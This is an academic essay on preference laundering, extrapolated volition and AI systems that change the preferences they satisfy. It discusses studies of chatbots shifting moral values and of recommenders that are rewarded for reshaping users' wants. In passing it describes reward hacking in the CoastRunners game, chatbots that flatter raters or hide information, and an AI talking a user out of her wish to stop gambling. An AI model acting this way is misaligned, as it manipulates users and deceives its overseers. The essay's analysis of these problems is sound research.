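Researchers can show people their own conflicting choices instead of deciding for them which one was the mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried this in a three-stage experiment with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University.

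1. Participants saw six standard rules of rational choice, drawn with coloured circles, and decided for each whether they would rather have the rule choose for them or choose for themselves. They also saw a reversed version of each rule, for example that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The researchers had picked lotteries that often lead people to break the rules.
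3. They saw each case where their choices broke a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Any decision could determine what participants earned, so they had a reason to take each one seriously. They accepted the standard rules about 85 per cent of the time and the reversed rules about 10 per cent of the time. But people who accepted a rule still broke it in 30 per cent of the relevant choices, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not accepted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

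The table shows what people did when they saw the conflict. The rows add up to slightly less than 100 per cent because a few people made some other change.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking A from A, B and C means picking A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
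| The same choice gets the same answer each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Changing a part that two lotteries share does not affect the choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not affect the choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| A lottery with better chances throughout wins | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

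Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by people's own standards. The reversed rules make this more convincing. If participants had only wanted to please the researchers, they should have been just as ready to change their choices to fit a silly rule, but they more often dropped the rule.

People may leave a conflict in place without rejecting the rule. Almost everyone accepted the rule about better chances throughout, and it is hard to think of a reason to break it when only money is at stake. Yet people left nearly half of those conflicts alone. They may have missed the problem or been tired. In a version where choosing for oneself cost a dollar, people left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last.

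Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data. The original comparison gave extra weight to people who broke many rules and treated several choices by one person as if they came from different people. After correcting for this, Bayle and colleagues found that people were reliably more willing to revise their choices to follow a standard rule than to follow its reverse in only the first two cases in the table. For the rule about repeating the same choice, too few people had accepted the reverse for the comparison to show much.

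They then tested the first rule on 451 people online. People who had accepted the rule and broken it revised an average of 21 per cent of their violations to fit it, compared with 7 per cent for the reversed rule. The equivalent laboratory figures were about 71 and 17 per cent. The effect is therefore real but may be much smaller outside the laboratory. Inattention probably explains part of the drop, since 51 per cent of the online participants accepted the reversed rule.

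In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people went on breaking the rule about mixing lotteries after reading arguments in its favour, and recent experiments by Humphrey and Kruse found the same. Bayle and colleagues take this as a sign that people reject the rule, but they also suggest that rules about mixtures are harder to understand. An economist should respect the choices if people reject the rule and correct them if people misunderstand it, but she can't tell which from the rate of revision alone.

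These experiments also test less than the information condition requires. Participants already knew each lottery's prizes and odds, so they learned only that their choices conflicted with a rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) similarly show people their inconsistent choices and let them reconsider. A respondent who has never lived in pain would need to learn what it is like as well as whether her answers agree. Suppose she values a year in the worse state at 0.7 under one wording and 0.85 under the other. She can make her answers consistent by adopting either figure, and whether the health service pays for the drug depends on which one she picks.

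## Idealised preferences and extrapolated values as targets for AI

An economist who measures people's preferences usually passes the results to an official, who decides what to do. An AI assistant may act for someone directly, answering letters, booking appointments and moving money. Like the economist, its designers have difficulty working out what people want. They must also decide whether it should serve what people want, what is good for them, or something else.

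Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that a system could follow:

- Instructions: what I tell it to do.
- Expressed intentions: what I mean it to do.
- Revealed preferences: what my behaviour shows I prefer.
- Informed preferences: what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed.
- Interests: what is objectively best for me.
- Values: what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this.

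King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got exactly that. Similarly, an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles, scoring highly without finishing the race. A system that understood what people meant would avoid such mistakes, but people can also intend to do something harmful, as Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, does when he intends to drink milk.

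Gabriel's reasons for not aligning AI with revealed preferences alone resemble the reasons for laundering preferences. People prefer things that harm them, for example through ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And people who have had few opportunities may want less because they think they are entitled to no more. He adds that we can learn little from behaviour about what people would prefer in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies.

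Using informed preferences avoids many errors, but the designer must decide how to correct the behaviour she observes. Gabriel's main objection comes from David Hume, who thought that someone could be fully informed and skilled at choosing means, yet have any aim, including harming themselves or others. We could also require people's aims to be worthwhile, which would rule out a life spent counting blades of grass, but philosophers disagree about which aims qualify. Gabriel finds more agreement about interests such as health, education and relationships. Stealing may be in my interest, however, and that doesn't entitle me to steal. He therefore favours moral principles, which can combine a user's directions with limits on what a system may do. Since people disagree about morality, he looks for principles they could all accept as fair, without first settling which moral theory is true.

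His objection to informed preferences covers two problems that need different solutions. If a user wants to hurt someone, a system can refuse for the victim's sake, regardless of what would be good for the user. But refusing for that reason doesn't settle whether informed preferences are the right guide when a choice affects only the user's own life.

### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a target for a far more powerful system, a superintelligence acting on behalf of all humanity. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his "volition". To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what they would want if they changed in certain ways, which the proposal lists.

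| Clause | What it means | Nearest laundering condition |
|---|---|---|
| We "knew more" | Fred learns where the diamond is | Information |
| We "thought faster" | Someone planning to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks thinks for another week and finds a simpler way | Careful reasoning, which most information conditions include |
| We "were more the people we wished we were" | Fred loses a hatred that he hopes to outgrow | Endorsement |
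| We "had grown up farther together" | People develop through contact with one another | None |
| The extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" | Where the result depends on decisions humanity has yet to make, the system leaves options open | None |
| Our wishes "cohere rather than interfere" | The system acts on wishes that many people strongly share and few strongly oppose | None |
| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Each person's volition includes only the desires they would want it to include | Endorsement |
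| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The process can rewrite or replace itself | None |

Yudkowsky illustrates the clause about the people we wished we were with an example. Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, and invents the excuse that Steve hurts people. But Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

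A filter for endorsement would also exclude Fred's desire to kill Steve, but it would leave his other desires alone. Extrapolation is based on what Fred would want if he were changed, so it may also affect desires unrelated to Steve. Yudkowsky imagines someone who cannot choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would move to Australia if he were nicer. Extrapolation is therefore an idealisation, and a more ambitious one than Railton's, because it improves a person's character as well as their knowledge and reasoning.

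Improving people by their own standards can go wrong if the standards are bad. Owen is ashamed of dancing in his kitchen and wishes he didn't want to dance. If an AI system fulfils that wish, he loses the dancing, whereas he may lose the shame instead if the system first gives him more knowledge.

None of the laundering conditions matches the clause about growing up together, because launderers consider one person at a time. Yudkowsky includes it because people don't develop in isolation, and because he thinks company helps make them nicer. Whether growing up together would help Marta, the servant who never learned to read, depends on the company. She might meet women who expect more from life, or she might spend more years absorbing her employers' ideas. Yudkowsky allows that humanity's volition might be to leave out some social influences, but he gives no test for oppression. He relies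 on people eventually rejecting it, as Americans came to reject segregated buses.

The extrapolation is also not restricted to self-regarding preferences, so malicious preferences count unless their owners would outgrow them or other people's wishes outweigh them. Yudkowsky says that a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. This gives some protection to the minority in Bernard Williams's example, whose neighbours want them gone. But the protection depends on numbers and strength of feeling, so it might fail against a large enough majority. Chang gave the same warning about discounting prejudice.

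### When to stop extrapolating

Yudkowsky names three signs that an extrapolation may be unreliable. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone might equally well end up wanting either of two things. Muddle is inconsistency, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, ranging from conclusions they would readily accept to ones they could not understand.

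Yudkowsky wanted these signs to weaken a reason for acting more than a reason for holding back. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the system to ask a programmer or shut down safely.

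While writing the essay, he came to think that rules requiring broad agreement might make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt, so he no longer regarded them as a fixed part of the starting design. He also stressed that extrapolated volition was only a starting point, meant to find out what kind of system or constitution humanity would want. That system or constitution might not involve extrapolating anyone's wishes.

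### Ruth's savings

Laundered preferences and extrapolated values both start from what people want and correct it, but they differ in several ways that matter to AI designers.

| | Laundered preferences | Extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To identify what is good for a person | To decide what a powerful system should do, given everything people care about |
| Starting point | One person's desires | The minds of everyone now alive |
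| Distance from the actual person | None for a filter, and anything from slight to extreme for an idealisation | Potentially extreme, though distance weakens the case for acting |
| Disagreement between people | Left to a separate theory of how to combine people's interests | Part of the procedure, which looks for wishes that cohere |
| Dependence on the path of reflection | Little for a filter, but serious for full information | Serious, since character and company change as well as knowledge |

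The difference in purpose can lead to different acts. Ruth, a hypothetical retired nurse, has £250,000 in savings, which an AI assistant manages. Her desires for a comfortable old age have a total strength of 30. She also wants a polluted river restored, with a strength of 50, and doesn't mind who restores it. She has thought for ten years about giving her savings to the project. She knows what a poor old age is like because she nursed her mother through one. She is glad that she cares so much about the river, and nobody pressed her into caring about it.

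| What counts | Give the money away | Keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regarding desires only | −30 | +30 |
| Everything she wants | 50 − 30 = +20 | 30 − 50 = −20 |

An assistant that served only Ruth's laundered, self-regarding preferences would keep the money, while one that served her extrapolated values would give it away, assuming further thought would not change her mind.

The self-regarding condition gives a believable account of Ruth's wellbeing here, because the gift is a real sacrifice. That doesn't mean her assistant should prevent it. If a bank refused to make her transfer because generosity was bad for her, she could fairly complain that the money was hers to give. The assistant should still take her wellbeing into account. It should tell her how the gift will leave her worse off, and if a nephew with access to the account proposes the same donation, it should recognise that he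 would be giving away her money.

Suppose instead that Ruth has never mentioned giving her savings away, but the assistant predicts that she would want to after ten years of thought. Yudkowsky's advice for people would forbid giving the money away. He thinks nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and like to meddle. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the person should accept the friend's decision. Yudkowsky exempts a superintelligence from this rule because he thinks a genie that explained why a wish was deadly and then granted it anyway would not be helping. An assistant that often misjudges people has the weaknesses that justify the rule for friends, so it should follow the rule too.

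### Sobel's objections on LessWrong

Working out what humanity would want may require working out what each person would want, so crazy88 and a co-author ask in their LessWrong post whether Sobel's objections to fully informed advisers also defeat extrapolated volition. One answer is that an ideal adviser theory is an account of what a person's good consists in, so it must give a plausible answer in every case, whereas extrapolation only has to help an AI system find out with reasonable accuracy what is of value to someone. Extrapolated preferences would then serve as evidence of what is good for a person, much as preferences do in Hausman and McPherson's approach to economics. This raises the same question of how to check the evidence without an independent account of what is good.

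crazy88 and the co-author also describe a way to extrapolate one person that avoids some of Sobel's objections, based on an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

1. The system simulates many versions of Irena, starting from different ages and developing along different paths.
2. It gives some of them seats in a parliament.
3. They vote on her choices and make trades with one another.

Members of the parliament who love the city might win the vote on where Irena lives by promising the others that she will spend every summer in the village. No member has to live through every possible life, so there is no need for amnesia, and Irena at twenty and Irena at seventy can negotiate their disagreements. A commenter objected that few people would accept voting as the final way to compare different people's wellbeing, and asked why it should be acceptable within one person. The parliament may be good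 enough for making a decision, but its votes don't show that the losing members were wrong.

The post acknowledges other problems. No member of the parliament could compare her own life with all the others. If most paths would drive Irena mad, a parliament chosen at random would be mostly mad. And simulations detailed enough to vote on her behalf might be beings we have obligations to.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that philosophers and programmers need different things from a definition. A chess program can't follow an instruction to make "good moves" unless it can compute which moves are good. Extrapolation is attractive because it suggests such a computation. A system could model how a person decides, replace their false beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. If someone reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, the corrected model will choose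 water. He conceded that separating a real person's values from their beliefs is hard.

Sobel worried that an adviser might think the actual person better off dead. Yudkowsky suggested that the adviser would be judging an ordinary life as a loss from her own position, and people typically feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. Such judgements are already inconsistent, so making a person's preferences consistent would require replacing these judgements with ones about the outcomes themselves. This explanation seems incomplete. Suppose the adviser's life is worth 100, an ordinary life 20 and death 0. If losses count double, falling to an ordinary life feels like −160 and dying feels like −200, so she should still prefer the ordinary life. She would prefer death only if she didn't count it as a loss, perhaps because nobody would be left to feel it.

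Yudkowsky replies more convincingly to the claim that one must live a life in order to judge it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin a wonderful idea, but he doesn't accept this as a reason to give him any. He would rather use his present values to judge what future experiences would be like. This keeps the adviser close to the actual person, but someone who has never tried pineapple or city life then judges them by values that trying them might change.

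### Who chooses how to extrapolate

Somebody has to decide which paths of reflection the system simulates. Under Yudkowsky's clause about extrapolating people as they would wish, people decide this for themselves, which seems fair but may not give a single answer. Suppose a system asks Owen how it should work out what he really values. Today he might choose a year of conversation with the elders his parents trust. Afterwards he would probably be surer that dancing is wicked, and grateful for their guidance. If he had spent the year at a dance school instead, he might have lost his shame and decided that dancing was the only way to see the question clearly.

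Owen would end up approving of whichever method was used, so his approval afterwards cannot show which method was better. Relying on his approval beforehand means trusting his present opinions about methods more than his present opinions about dancing, although he learned both from his parents. More facts may not help, because the two Owens these methods produce could know all the same things about dancing and care about them differently.

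A designer could act only on what every reasonable method of idealisation agrees about. Irena would prefer the house without mould however anyone informed her, and Owen would presumably reject being tortured after either year. A designer could also treat the extrapolated Owens as advisers whom the real Owen may consult or ignore. That seems the better role for them in an assistant, but it gives up the hope that there is already a fact about what Owen would ultimately value that a system could compute, since the answer would depend partly on whom he decides to trust.

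### What preferences are made from

Both laundering and extrapolation start from preferences or desires. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is the wrong place to start. They criticise four common assumptions: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that a system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

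Many AI systems learn what people want by assuming that they usually choose what they prefer, with some random error. On the most common model, the probability that someone makes choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]).

Here U measures how much the person prefers an outcome, E is the expected value, and β measures how reliably they choose what they prefer. If β is zero, they choose at random, and as β rises, they choose the best option more often.

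Suppose Nadia, who took her snacks from whatever shelf was at eye level, chooses between a banana and chocolate on 100 days and takes the chocolate on 73 of them. With β set to 1, the model implies that chocolate is worth about one unit more to her than the banana, since e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73. But if the canteen put the chocolate at eye level on those 73 days, that difference reflects shelf position rather than her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out more generally that human errors are systematic, not random. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that behaviour fits implausible explanations as well as sensible ones. For example, reversing the signs of both β and U in the formula leaves every probability the same, so the choices that suggest Nadia likes chocolate fit equally well with her hating chocolate and reliably choosing what she hates.

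Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and a better model of error would not remove it. If Irena is asked whether she prefers the village or the city, she may have to produce an answer from her loyalty to her family, her love of bridges and her wish for independence, and she may have no common scale on which to weigh them. A system that has only a number for how much she prefers the city cannot predict how she would answer if those reasons changed. This is a strong objection to learning from choices alone, but it is weaker against philosophers like Thoma, who starts from desires about the features of options.

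Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align a system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and would have everyone affected negotiate those standards. This makes Ruth's case easier, because the system would not need to work out what she would want if she were fully informed. A good assistant, like a good accountant, would make sure she understood the cost and then transfer the money. It would refuse to help her take her nephew's savings for the river, however much she wanted to.

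But people bring their existing preferences to a negotiation. If Marta's household were negotiating standards for an AI assistant, her employers might propose that it help servants with their duties but never teach them to read, and Marta might sincerely accept. Everyone affected would have agreed, but the standard would still reflect what Marta had learned to expect.

### If people never agree

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", their name for the idea that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would end up agreeing. They see extrapolated volition as an example of "mistake theory", the blogger Scott Alexander's term for treating disagreement as the result of error. They point to disagreements that persist despite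 more education and time to think, such as those between cultures over whether fairness means equal shares or shares that depend on need, effort or rank.

Yudkowsky's proposal relies on convergence less than this suggests. He thought it quite unlikely that everyone would arrive at a single grand moral theory, and his system would leave options open where people's futures diverged. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated versions treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. Their better objection is that extrapolation still gives an imagined, improved humanity authority over the people who exist. Rosati made a similar complaint about advisers, and it is more serious when the adviser's conclusions govern everybody.

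Leibo and colleagues propose that AI systems should know more about the setting they work in and keep adapting to feedback, that communities should shape the norms of the systems they use, and that many overlapping authorities should share control. A comedy-writing assistant could then tell a mildly offensive joke that would be out of place in technical support. This works well for manners and humour, but less well when a community disagrees about how to treat its own members, because somebody has to decide who speaks for the community. Leibo and colleagues say that local norms must respect the constraints of the wider society, so Marta's protection would depend on those constraints.

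Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would set firmer limits. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary. They argue that a system that faithfully represented such values would help perpetuate them, and that negotiation between people who hold them could end up endorsing them. They would have every system aim at competence while being factually accurate, honest and lawful. Systems that meet these requirements could then adapt to different cultures and to reasonable disagreements about values.

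Kazeev and Phan say that extrapolated volition already presupposes accuracy and competence, because it is defined as what people would want if they knew more and thought better. But it does not presuppose honesty. For example, overstating how well a treatment works may encourage patients to keep taking it, and an idealised humanity might approve of the lie. If so, a system that followed extrapolated volition would deceive the patient, while one bound by the floor's honesty requirement would not. This is an advantage of the floor for people who want to trust what a system tells them, even when it predicts they would later forgive a lie.

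The floor excludes fewer harmful values than the paper's examples suggest. By the paper's figures, hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so a system required to act lawfully could still advise parents there on how to do it. The system would have to report the evidence of harm to be accurate, but the paper lets the user's goal determine what counts as a competent answer, and a parent may care more about obedience than about the harm. Ruling out that advice requires a further judgement about what children are owed.

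Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They note that users may prefer flattery to truth, or quick answers to understanding, so satisfying their preferences can harm their wellbeing. Unlike Yudkowsky, they don't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and they are concerned with systems in use now. They hope to draw on four accounts of a good life (pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and virtue) rather than choose one.

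To avoid paternalism, Laukkonen and colleagues would let each user decide what the system should aim at. Some people could ask it simply to follow instructions, and others could authorise it to hold them to their long-term goals. In effect, users would apply an endorsement condition to themselves. This would suit Irena, who wishes she did not want to play the slot machines. She could tell her assistant in the morning to block gambling sites, without anyone imposing a view of the good life on her.

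The difficulty comes at midnight, when Irena tells the assistant to remove the block. Obeying would make her earlier instruction useless, but refusing would overrule her present wishes in favour of the ones she had that morning, and the assistant needs a reason to think those have more authority. Her consent in the morning is a better reason than a prediction about what an ideal Irena would say, because she actually gave it. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and the assistant may be unable to tell whether she has given in to a craving or has decided, on reflection, that an occasional evening at the slot machines does her no harm.

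## AI systems that change the preferences they satisfy

Irena's request at midnight to unblock the gambling sites is hard to judge even if her assistant has had no effect on what she wants. Suppose its developers trained it to keep her satisfied, and over several months it has talked her out of her guilt about the slot machines. She used to wish she did not want to play, but now she plays every night and is glad that she wants to. Her desire has always met the information condition, and it now meets the endorsement condition too, but only because the assistant changed her mind.

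A preference may pass a test only because of an earlier influence, as with Marta, the servant who never learned to read. An AI system can influence millions of people at once, adapting to each of them, and its training may reward it for making their wants easier to satisfy. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, concludes that people's choices are not always independent evidence of their welfare, since a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create.

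Even short conversations with chatbots can change people's values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chatbots moved people's moral judgements in a chosen direction, stricter or more lenient, and that the shifts persisted for 14 days. The wording of a question can also affect which preferences people report. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked some people which of two routes they preferred and others which they preferred "to start with". The researchers hoped the second wording would make answers fit one model of how people compare routes, but it moved the answers towards a different model.

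### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of the problem. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step the system takes an action a, the world moves from state s to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the result. That function never changes, so the model assumes that people's preferences don't either. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

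⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, which include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. R_θ gives the scores the person would give while in cognitive state θ. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′ when action a is taken in states s and θ, so one action can change both what happens and how the person scores it.

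In one of their examples, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to normal. In his natural state, Bob scores each step of doing nothing at 10 and each step of conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at −100 and 100. A designer could add up the scores of Bob as he was at the start, as he is at each step, or as he is at the end:

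initial: Σ R_θ₀(s, a, s′)  current: Σ R_θₜ(s, a, s′)  final: Σ R_θ_H(s, a, s′)

Here θ₀, θₜ and θ_H are Bob's cognitive states at the start, at step t and at the end. The table gives the totals when Bob starts in his natural state.

| Whose scores count | Nothing, two steps | Conspiracies, two steps | Nothing, three steps | Conspiracies, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Bob | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |
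| Bob at each step | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Final Bob | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |

If the system scores outcomes by Bob's initial preferences, it should leave him alone. If it uses his final preferences, it should convert him straight away. If it scores each step by the preferences he has at that step, converting him is worthwhile only from the third step, when his later enthusiasm makes up for his first objection.

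A system that follows Bob's initial preferences protects him only because he starts out sensible. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and reconvert him if he loses interest. Following initial preferences can also mean pushing people into lives they will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet, although he would dislike life as one. If his assistant follows his initial preferences, it should talk him into poetry and keep him at it, however miserable he becomes.

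Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already make this choice without saying so. A recommender that maximises clicks over time roughly follows current preferences, because users click on what they want at the time. Developers often train chatbots on the judgements of people who have just read the chatbot's answers, which is closer to using final preferences. A chatbot can therefore score better by flattering those people or hiding information from them.

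Making a system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives, as the two-step totals show, but can create others. Clickbait gets an immediate click but makes users trust later recommendations less, so the incentive to recommend it is strongest for a system that considers only the next click.

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she does not want nudges. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants them, even at times when she will be tired again. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the scores can produce both results.

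The scores leave out facts that could explain the difference, for example that Bob's new beliefs are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might help, but doubt designers could ever include everything relevant. Adaptive preferences raise a similar difficulty, because knowing that a preference has changed doesn't settle whether it should count.

To avoid judging which influences are legitimate, they propose that every version of the person must like the system's policy π at least as much as inaction:

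EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the standards of θ. From the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it could not improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another. This rule protects Bob, since his natural self objects to every conspiracy theory. But tired Diana objects to every nudge, so her trainer can do nothing for her either.

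Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for AI systems that can change people's preferences and found that each either permitted influence that seems wrong or was too cautious to be useful. One of the eight scores everything by a single privileged set of preferences, as extrapolated volition does. This works if the designer picks the right set, but the model provides no way to identify that set.

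Later work applies the problem to whole societies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a system which holds its users to their past preferences becomes more misaligned as the society around them changes.

### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that a rule requiring every version of a person to agree would usually recommend doing nothing. They think some influence is unavoidable and often welcome, and they want to govern it. Their system would try to improve a person's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints on how it changes the person. They treat preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and they model beliefs separately.

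| Constraint | What it requires | Nearest laundering condition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers of a person's preferences do not conflict too much | Endorsement | Layers that agree because one source shaped them all, as with Marta |
| Reflective endorsement | The person at the end has little to object to | Endorsement | Approval that the system itself produced |
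| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline | Formation | Whether the change was an improvement |
| Epistemic integrity | Errors in the beliefs behind preferences do not grow | Information | Errors the person already had, and persuasion that uses only truths |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open | None | Which options are worth keeping |

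The second constraint uses the person's final preferences, so Bob would pass it as a contented conspiracy theorist. The fourth protects him, because it requires that

E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ)

for every belief b that affects what he wants. Conspiracy theories would make his beliefs less accurate, so the system may not spread them.

This constraint on factual error is weaker than the information condition. Kanwal and Tran require only that a system not make errors worse, though they add that it may help to correct them. An assistant could therefore meet this constraint while fetching milk for Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, without mentioning that it would make him ill. The constraint also doesn't help Irena if her assistant told her nothing false. It might have reminded her every evening that she could afford to lose a little and that most people have some indulgence. Both remarks may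 be true, but repeating them could still weaken her wish to stop.

The limit on influence might help her, since it applies whether or not the system lies. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences a person is expected to have with the system and those expected under the baseline. The system must satisfy

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for all t,

where B is a total budget and δ a cap at each moment. Because the sum counts the distance at every step, lasting changes use up more of the budget. Suppose that reading lessons move Marta's preferences by 1 unit and she loves books for the next fifty weeks, which costs 50. A manipulative campaign that moves a voter by 10 units for the three weeks before an election costs 30. With a budget of 40 and a cap of 10, the campaign is allowed and the lessons are not.

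Kanwal and Tran recognise part of this problem. They say that no intervention does not work as a baseline when someone's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, and that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. A tutor would have taught Marta to love books too, so the lessons would use little or none of the budget. But whoever chooses that baseline has already decided that learning to read is a legitimate way to change her. Theorists who wanted to exclude preferences formed under oppression had to make the same kind of judgement. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the budget and the measure of distance for later research, and say that these choices will depend partly on values.

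### Recording the reasons behind a preference

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) think the problem starts with how designers represent what people care about. They argue that a ranking of options does not distinguish love from addiction or social pressure. Like earlier critics of laundering, they object that correcting the ranking requires standards from outside it. To help AI systems and the institutions around them jointly serve people's values, they propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how values justify choices and support one another.

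In one such model, a person's values are the things they attend to when making a meaningful choice, except those that matter only as a means to something else. An assistant that helps a user live healthily might find that she cares about vitality and joy in movement, and stop trying to optimise her blood test results.

Edelman and colleagues collected values of this kind by having a language model interview Americans about questions such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. People who at first wanted it to quote the Bible against abortion later mentioned things like a chance to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the researchers used these judgements to find the values the group thought wisest. In a representative sample, 89 per cent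 agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

This approach combines the endorsement condition with a condition on formation. People must endorse a value for reasons, and a change counts as growth if, for example, the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. Owen, who is ashamed of dancing, might come to see that his parents' rule overlooked harmless joy. But an assistant could persuade Irena that her old wish to stop gambling overlooked the value of relaxation. Whether that is a correction depends on whose judgement we use, and the assistant has already changed hers. The same doubt applies to the interviews. The model may have helped people to express what they already cared about, or it may have steered them towards milder answers, and their belief that the process was fair doesn't show which it did. Edelman and colleagues list the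 difference between genuine moral help and subtle manipulation as an open question.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tries to draw this line in real conversations with chatbots. Its instructions for classifying conversations do not count a change of values as distortion if it follows from correcting a factual mistake, or if the user thoughtfully adopts the chatbot's view and feels that it authentically represents their values. These are versions of the information and endorsement conditions. They rightly exempt ordinary moral learning, but they may also exempt the most successful manipulation, since its victims are the least likely to feel that anything is wrong.

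### What three experiments measured

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) examines whether people do better to tell an AI agent what they want or to let it see what they choose. Each of 267 people made 13 choices between lotteries and wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, received a person's choices, and another received that person's instructions. Both then predicted the person's choice from each of 13 new pairs of lotteries.

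The agent given the person's choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and the agent given written instructions was right 71 per cent of the time. An agent with no information about the person was right 65 per cent of the time. Two well-chosen observations were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Where one agent did better, 56 per cent of people delegated to it, which is not reliably better than guessing.

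Ellis and Huang measured how well an agent predicts choices, not whether its decisions are good for anyone. If someone's new choice was a mistake by their own standards, an agent that made the same mistake scored a success. The agents also could not change what people wanted, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that someone uses for years.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm favoured tweets it expected people to engage with, for instance by replying or lingering. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets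 like each one.

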